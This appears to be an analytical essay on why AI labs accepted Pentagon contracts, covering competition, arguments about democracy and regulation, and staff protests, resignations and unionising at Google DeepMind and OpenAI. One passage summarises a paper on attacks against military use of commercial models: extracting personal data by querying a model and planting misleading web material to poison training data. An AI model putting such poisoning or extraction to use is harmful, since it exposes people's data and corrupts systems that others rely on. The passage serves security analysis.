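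The negotiations of early 2026 are better evidence of competitive pressure. While Anthropic resisted, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all discussing terms for military use of their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then signed within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. A buyer with several willing suppliers can insist on terms that it might have to drop if they all refused. But competition did not remove every limit. OpenAI obtained a stronger surveillance clause days after signing, and Anthropic kept its two bans even though rivals stood to gain from its exclusion.

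### The belief that democracies must lead

Amodei, Hassabis and Manyika argue that democratic countries must stay ahead in AI. An OpenAI employee said in a report carried by KQ2 that many employees there also accept that the company should support the government in its competition with China.

A lab that acts on this belief should try to keep its best technology away from autocracies and protect democratic freedoms at home, even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic fits best because it asked for tighter controls on chip exports and refused to drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Google fits less well because it gave up its pledge on surveillance along with the one on weapons. Meta wanted American models to become the world's standard, but published them in a form that the Chinese military could use.

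The belief alone also doesn't explain the timing, since China was already a rival when OpenAI and Meta wrote their bans. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders secured a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. Eleven years later, Hassabis helped announce the end of Google's pledge. He may have sincerely changed his mind because AI had become far more useful to armies, but his employer's commercial interests had moved in the same direction.

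Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the argument itself. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to analyze the risks of nuclear power. In Starr's division of labor, engineers estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

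Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI in military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have relied on their own judgment instead, and have used the supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk. Starr regarded letting technical experts make such decisions as a mark of autocracy. If a country tries to stay ahead of an autocracy by letting companies decide how many mistakes a targeting system may make, it is therefore giving up some of the democratic control it wants to defend.

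This is a good argument against skipping tests and public debate. It does not show that the labs are insincere, or that a democracy should refuse the technology once it has set a limit. The paper's doubts about whether AI works well enough to give an advantage have also held up poorly, since within a year the Pentagon was struggling to replace Claude in important systems. But the missing limits still matter, because a useful system can fail too often for the job it does.

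### A say in how armed forces use AI

Brad Smith of Microsoft argued in 2018 that a company that leaves the military market loses its influence there. Altman made a sharper version of this argument to OpenAI's staff in March 2026, warning that xAI might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want", according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. Kendall, the former acquisitions chief, makes the corresponding argument for governments. He says armies adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, so people should concentrate on managing it and applying the laws of war.

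If the labs wanted influence, they should have obtained limits that the Pentagon would not otherwise have accepted. OpenAI's negotiations produced one good example, the March 2026 clause on tracking Americans with purchased data. Project Maven also supports Altman's warning, since Palantir continued the work after Google left.

The rest of the record is less encouraging. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier in January 2026, although it was already working with Anthropic under narrower terms. According to Toh and Mullins, Emil Michael concluded that "one private company" could not hold the military's rules and policies. Google's reported contract gives it no veto over lawful operations. The presence of other labs also did not keep xAI from winning the same kind of contract in July 2025.

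Refusing together might have worked better than competing for influence. If OpenAI and Google had also refused the terms that Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Pentagon would have had to compromise or rely on xAI and models anyone can download. Altman feared it would turn to those alternatives, while the employees who asked their leaders to "stand together" hoped it would compromise. The labs never tried refusing together, so it is not known who was right.

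The argument about careful suppliers also assumes that care is enough to make a commercial model suitable for military use. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) dispute this on technical grounds in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that policymakers have focused on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and neglected existing military uses such as surveillance and finding targets.

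They begin with the training data. Developers train commercial models on huge collections of internet material, including personal information. An adversary may be able to extract some of this information by querying the model, without obtaining its parameters, and use it to identify or track people. An adversary can also plant misleading material on websites from which developers are likely to collect data. Because a lab cannot trace everything that went into its model, an army that installs the model may import a weakness that nobody knows about.

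The paper therefore suggests that governments may need to keep military systems separate from commercial models and remove personal data from training. It acknowledges that a purely military model would still make mistakes and could leak information. Some of its most alarming examples are Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. These were not foundation models, so they show the danger of acting on unreliable predictions but not how often Claude or Gemini would make the same errors.

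A lab with an excellent usage policy can still supply a model whose training data contains a hidden flaw. A government could reply that its present software and human analysts also fail, and that an enemy with better tools may kill more of its soldiers. That is a fair reason to compare the risks, but it does not solve the security problem.

### Escape from civilian rules

Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies were "framing too much regulation as a national security liability". This describes the companies' lobbying well. The stronger claim, that they took up military work to avoid civilian rules, would be true only if those rules were a burden when the companies changed course and military work offered a way to avoid them.

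In January 2024 neither condition held for OpenAI to any great extent. The main American rule was the 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Khlaaf and colleagues noted that almost no existing model passed this threshold, which left current military uses outside the reporting duties. Most civilian models were also below the threshold, so OpenAI did not need a defense customer to benefit. The EU's coming AI Act was a larger worry, but its exemption for exclusively military systems would not cover ChatGPT.

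Anthropic introduced its exceptions about three weeks after Colorado's governor signed a law that exempted some work connected with defense contracts, but there is no sign that the exemption influenced Anthropic's decision. The law was mainly about decisions such as hiring and lending, and would have imposed few duties on a lab that analyzed foreign intelligence.

Google changed its AI principles on February 4, 2025, two days after the EU AI Act's first bans took effect. The bans covered some kinds of facial recognition. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights contrasted the EU's strict treatment of surveillance with its exemption for military uses. But removing a voluntary pledge did not exempt Google from the Act, and facial-recognition systems banned under the Act remained illegal.

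The labs could have sought a less direct benefit by becoming so valuable to national security that politicians would hesitate to regulate their public products. This explanation fits the reported fears at Meta in late 2024 and OpenAI's later proposal to exchange cooperation for preemption. However, OpenAI made that proposal 14 months after removing its ban, so it is better evidence of how the company used its new position than of why it first sought that position.

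Lobbying figures do little to settle the matter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that defense-specific lobbying by nine AI companies, some of them investors in Pentagon suppliers, rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Companies lobby on defense to win contracts, make government purchasing easier, and influence rules. The total does not show how much of the money, if any, went toward weakening civilian AI law.

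### Dissent inside the labs

Employees had forced Google out of Maven in 2018, so any company with reasons to pursue military work also had to consider whether its staff would stop it. By 2024, staff were less likely to do so. Hays reported that layoffs across the technology industry had discouraged protest and given employers more freedom to seek military business.

In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts. They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a body to prevent such access. Three months later Google had done none of this, according to TIME. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Less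 than a year later, Google dropped its pledge against both uses.

OpenAI employees raised similar objections in December 2024, when the company announced its partnership with Anduril. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that they doubted OpenAI could limit the technology to defense against drones. They also asked for more transparency.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to the largest joint protest. More than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt limits like Anthropic's, according to The Decoder. Signatures on a separate open letter grew from about 175 to nearly 1,000 at Google and from nearly 50 to about 100 at OpenAI. The signatories asked both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing.

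OpenAI signed its classified agreement anyway, but protest probably affected the wording. Palazzolo reported that current and former employees criticized the deal publicly over the weekend while more users uninstalled ChatGPT. On Monday night OpenAI announced the stronger surveillance clause. The timing suggests it was responding to the backlash, although nobody can separate the employees' influence from the customers'. Many employees objected more to the rushed process than to working with the government, which made revising the deal an easier concession than canceling it.

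Caitlin Kalinowski, who handled hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the company's military agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) cited her concerns about surveillance without judicial oversight and about lethal autonomy. OpenAI disputed early descriptions of her as the head of robotics, but not her reasons for leaving.

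At Google, more than 560 employees urged Pichai in April to refuse all classified work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. They argued that they would have no way to know whether the military used their work for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The number of signatures passed 600, but Google signed the agreement.

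Several people then left. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. According to Kanchwala (2026) in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, Alex Turner quit DeepMind after months of urging stronger restrictions. In October Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to make electrical grids more efficient, resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle reported that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday.

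Public resignations may understate the opposition. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life and that colleagues feared retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Google replied that employees had safe ways to raise concerns and that its policies prohibited retaliation. Even so, the people who resigned or signed letters are not a representative sample.

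In May 2026, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind in the UK supported a request for union recognition. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the vote was limited to union members. The members wanted Google to restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The last demand would let a researcher avoid weapons work without resigning, but Google could still assign the work to someone else.

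After talks with management failed to produce an agreement, two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee on November 12 to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On December 1, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described a vote among about 1,200 London employees as upcoming. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them, but it won't have to give up its Pentagon contract.
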